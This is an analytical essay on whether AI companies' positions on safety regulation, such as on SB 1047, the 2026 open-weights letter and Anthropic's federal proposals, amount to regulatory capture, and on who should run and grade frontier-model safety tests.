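The economist George Stigler set out the standard theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries usually seek regulation and benefit from it, because governments can do things for companies that companies can't do for themselves, such as keep out new competitors. A few firms each gain a lot from such a rule, so they lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to bother opposing it. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because heavy trucks competed with them. Stigler found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

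People who allege capture usually claim that incumbents benefit from a rule, that they sought it for that reason, and that the rule is therefore bad. Each claim needs its own evidence. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits. It stood to gain from selling substitutes, but the limits still protected the ozone layer.

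The claim that incumbents benefit is the easiest to check, because fixed costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. If a law required each developer to pay for a similar trial, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend about 0.4% of it, and a startup with $10 million would spend 19%. No current law requires this, but any mandatory testing has the same effect to some degree unless the law exempts small firms.

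Intent is harder to establish, but companies' conduct provides some evidence. If leading developers were using safety rules to shut out rivals, they would probably support expensive rules and oppose exemptions for smaller firms.

### Who lobbied over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a good test, because it would have imposed real costs and the main companies took public positions on it. Kohler describes most of these positions. Elon Musk announced his support on X in August 2024.

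| Who | Position | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | New costs and legal risk for its largest models, though rivals would have faced them too |
| Google | Against | Much the same as OpenAI |
| Meta | Against | Responsibility for modified copies of the weights it publishes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Possible costs for the AI companies it invests in |
| Anthropic | Cautiously in favour, after amendments | The same duties as its rivals, but it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required |
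| Elon Musk | In favour | Duties for his company xAI, but also for OpenAI, which he was suing |

Opposition to the bill does not fit regulatory capture well. OpenAI and Google, the two largest companies with closed models, fought the bill alongside startup investors, although an opponent quoted by Chamber of Progress called it "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps with closed models". Both companies behaved like firms that expected the costs to outweigh any protection from competitors.

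The accusation fits Anthropic better, though not very well. Anthropic already had a safety policy, which gave it an advantage, but OpenAI and Google had published similar policies by then. It asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before harm occurred and to drop a planned agency that would have overseen developers. Those changes reduced the bill's burden on every developer, including Anthropic's future rivals. A company that wanted a barrier to entry would have had more reason to ask for stricter requirements.

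Companies can also capture a rule by weakening it. Opponents of SB 1047 got their veto, and the law that followed, SB 53, has no ban on risky releases. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a more recent case in Massachusetts. Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. If OpenAI had wanted to burden startups, the stricter version would have served it better. Its choice looks more like an attempt to limit outside scrutiny, whereas critics usually accuse large companies of seeking rules that burden startups.

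Anthropic's choice is harder to interpret because regular independent testing would cost a small rival proportionally more, but would also give Anthropic less control over the testing.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Companies took sides again in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz. It accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes "premature restrictions". It also calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", a standard close to the one critics of hazard proxies demand.

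None of the open-weights letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. Willison counted 235 signatories by August 2, including Amazon. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists SpaceX, but Anthropic never signed.

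OpenAI's signature is weak evidence about its lobbying. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI may have seen no conflict, since it publishes some open models itself, or it may have wanted to avoid the criticism Anthropic was getting.

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's absence in a post Anthropic published days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he disputed its claims that wide access helps people develop safeguards and defend against attacks.

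Amodei has a point about the letter's evidence. Its signatories ask that harms be demonstrated before a restriction is imposed, but they support their own claim that openness improves safety mainly by comparing AI models to open-source software. Neither side had measured whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

Amodei supported three measures instead of a ban: tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argued there (2026) that these measures revealed the company's interest in limiting competition. He reasoned that tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, so punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warned that mandatory testing can turn into box-checking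 that only the largest companies can afford.

Masnick is right that a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's sales, and his argument is a good reply to anyone who defends the crackdown as a way to prevent misuse. But Amodei was mainly concerned that an authoritarian government might build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression, and misuse was secondary. Safety tests before a public release would not stop a government from training such a model in secret. The crackdown may therefore have a security purpose, though one unrelated to hazard proxies.

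In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) makes a different objection to government help against distillation. He argues that the companies selling access are best placed to stop the copying, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. Anthropic had disclosed that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout writes that if the state restricts open models while companies leave their services poorly guarded, it shields incumbents from the consequences of their own security failures. This is a good reason to require better account checks, whatever Anthropic's motives are.

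The newsletter Interconnects calls the distillation debate "largely a regulatory capture campaign" because the proposed solutions greatly benefit the organizations pushing for them. The only evidence offered for intent is this benefit, but a company that had suffered large-scale copying would ask for the same solutions.

Whether Masnick's worry about the cost of testing is justified depends on which developers have to test their models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise notes that a rich laboratory can afford such measures more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei endorsed exempting less capable models entirely, including those from startups and academia. This exemption would protect most small developers, but not a small team with a very capable model, the kind of competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear.

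### Dean Ball's post about Chinese models

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, provoked a sharper accusation. As a policy analyst, he had opposed SB 1047 for lack of evidence, and he later advised the White House on AI before joining OpenAI. On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, he posted a list of observations on X, which @onusoz (2026) reposted in full.

Ball wrote that he "would guess" the administration would eventually see that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. He said it could do this without a ban, by directing every agency to issue informal guidance that spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. In his example, the Federal Reserve would say in a bulletin that Chinese models might contain backdoors. "It needn't be that well justified," he added, since the aim was to make regulated businesses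 back off. He advised against frightening the large cloud companies out of hosting the models, because startups would then turn to less trustworthy providers.

Ball worded this as a prediction, and Stout reads it that way, though others have described it as a proposal. Some of it does sound like advice, particularly the remark that there is "a happy middle ground". @onusoz replied sarcastically that nothing accelerates progress like "crony capitalist cartels". Stout called the tactic protectionism without the usual burden of proving that a foreign rival had sold below cost and injured an American industry. He called an outright ban "regulatory capture" and said it would give a few American firms a legally protected advantage.

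The warnings Ball described would be arbitrary in the sense that matters most to critics of AI restrictions, because agencies would issue them with little regard for the evidence. Ball thought open models as capable as Kimi K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous, and said he might be fine with their release. OpenAI would gain if American businesses avoided Chinese models, but the post does not show that OpenAI sought such warnings. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that week that advances in Chinese open models were "not an argument against openness".

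This tactic does not involve test scores or compute thresholds. A government would not need a hazard proxy to protect domestic companies, and a published test with a stated threshold would make unsupported warnings harder to defend.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's accusation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. In August 2026 he argued that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would wait in long queues for approval while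 China adopted no such constraints. Amodei called this a false choice, and the columnist who reported the exchange in Fortune (2026) agreed.

Sacks made a more specific complaint in October about the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and he predicted that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

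The arithmetic supports him. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, the same run would cost less than $2 million by 2028, which many startups could afford. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would also conflict with Amodei's view that less capable models should be exempt, because models at that level will fall further behind the frontier every year. Anthropic could answer the complaint by adding a revenue limit like SB 53's, or by raising the threshold as the frontier advances.

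Safety advocates attacked the same draft for the opposite reason, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc. The draft required officials to go to court before blocking a model, which might also have protected Anthropic from another order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. That provision is better evidence of self-interest than the compute threshold, although any developer that had been through the June shutdown would want it, and its customers might too.

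On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five measures for frontier developers. Sacks again called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The measures would affect competition in different ways:

| Proposal | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | A fixed cost, heavier for small firms unless the law exempts them |
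| Outside testing | Also a fixed cost, but developers lose some control over the results |
| Evaluators inside the laboratories | A burden mainly on the largest developers |
| Government power to block risky training | Affects the most advanced developers first, though officials could use it to favour some firms |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Slows the leader and gives followers time to catch up |

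The waiting period fits Sacks's accusation least well. A rival six months behind could catch up by two or three months during a single wait if its own models were still too weak to trigger the rule. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose this unless it expected the rule to restrict its rivals more than itself.

The accusation of regulatory capture is stronger for practices that Anthropic already follows. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei promoted the company's voluntary adoption of some of his proposals. A law requiring them would cost Anthropic little extra and its competitors more. But a company that sincerely thought a practice was necessary would also adopt it first and then ask for a law, so this pattern is consistent with either motive.

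Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded these proposals, that advocating regulation gets Anthropic accused of capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was by then winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Karpf's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks a race among a few unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Distrust of Anthropic's motives can therefore support stronger independent regulation as easily as no regulation.

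### Companies that mark their own tests

Whatever their intentions, AI developers still write, run and grade most of the tests that determine how they release their own models, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.

Developers who control a safety test can bias it in two directions. They have a commercial reason to find their own models safe, or at least safe enough to sell with a filter, and when they help write a test for the whole industry, they have a reason to favour one that their rivals fail. For example, if a law judged models by how well their safeguards resist tampering, a company that keeps its model on its own servers could pass, but anyone who published weights would probably fail, even if the open model had less knowledge of biology. If regulators first measured what each model could do without safeguards, they would treat the two more evenly. Vaguer legal standards make it easier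 for an influential company to get the version it prefers.

Outside evaluators would reduce this problem, but who pays them matters. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators if the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less.

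A regulator could do the same for AI by assigning evaluators itself, charging developers a fee to fund them, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few people have the necessary expertise and many of them have worked for the developers. Evaluators would also need access to unreleased models, which the developers control.

Publishing more about the tests would help, with little downside. Developers could keep dangerous questions secret while publishing the range of possible scores (which Epoch AI said was missing for Anthropic's planning trial), what result would change their decision, and when they last changed that rule. Outsiders could then see whether a company had moved a threshold after its model crossed it.

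Exemptions for small firms reduce compliance costs but don't change who controls the tests. An exemption based on revenue protects a startup even if its model is dangerous. Basing the exemption on ability instead would limit it to weak models, but someone would have to test for ability first. A regulator could combine the two approaches by giving every developer a cheap initial test and paying for any further tests a small firm needs.

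States are now settling some of these details. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements SB 53 will have consequences across the country and abroad.

None of these reforms would validate a hazard proxy, because an independent evaluator would not know any better than a developer what score indicates that an attack is likely.

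### The critics' interests

The companies and investors who allege capture also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Gizmodo reports that Sacks and his venture capital firm said they had sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency investments, but questions about his position continued.

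A motive to call a model dangerous is a good reason to give someone's warning less weight. Suppose a neutral expert would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The expert's warning then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. If a company would also warn about 90% of dangerous models, but about 60% of safe ones because warnings help its lobbying or marketing, its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The company's warning is much weaker evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe.

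Anthropic's statements about danger should be discounted in this way. The company emphasized the risks of powerful models when it argued for regulation, but when its own product was off the market, it called the bypass that led to the June shutdown narrow. It may have been right both times. It has also acted against its immediate commercial interest, for example by launching Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions.

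Motives matter much less when other people can check the measurement. Active Site published its laboratory result even though it fell far short of the gain the team had planned for, and critics of AI restrictions can use that result without trusting anyone's motives.
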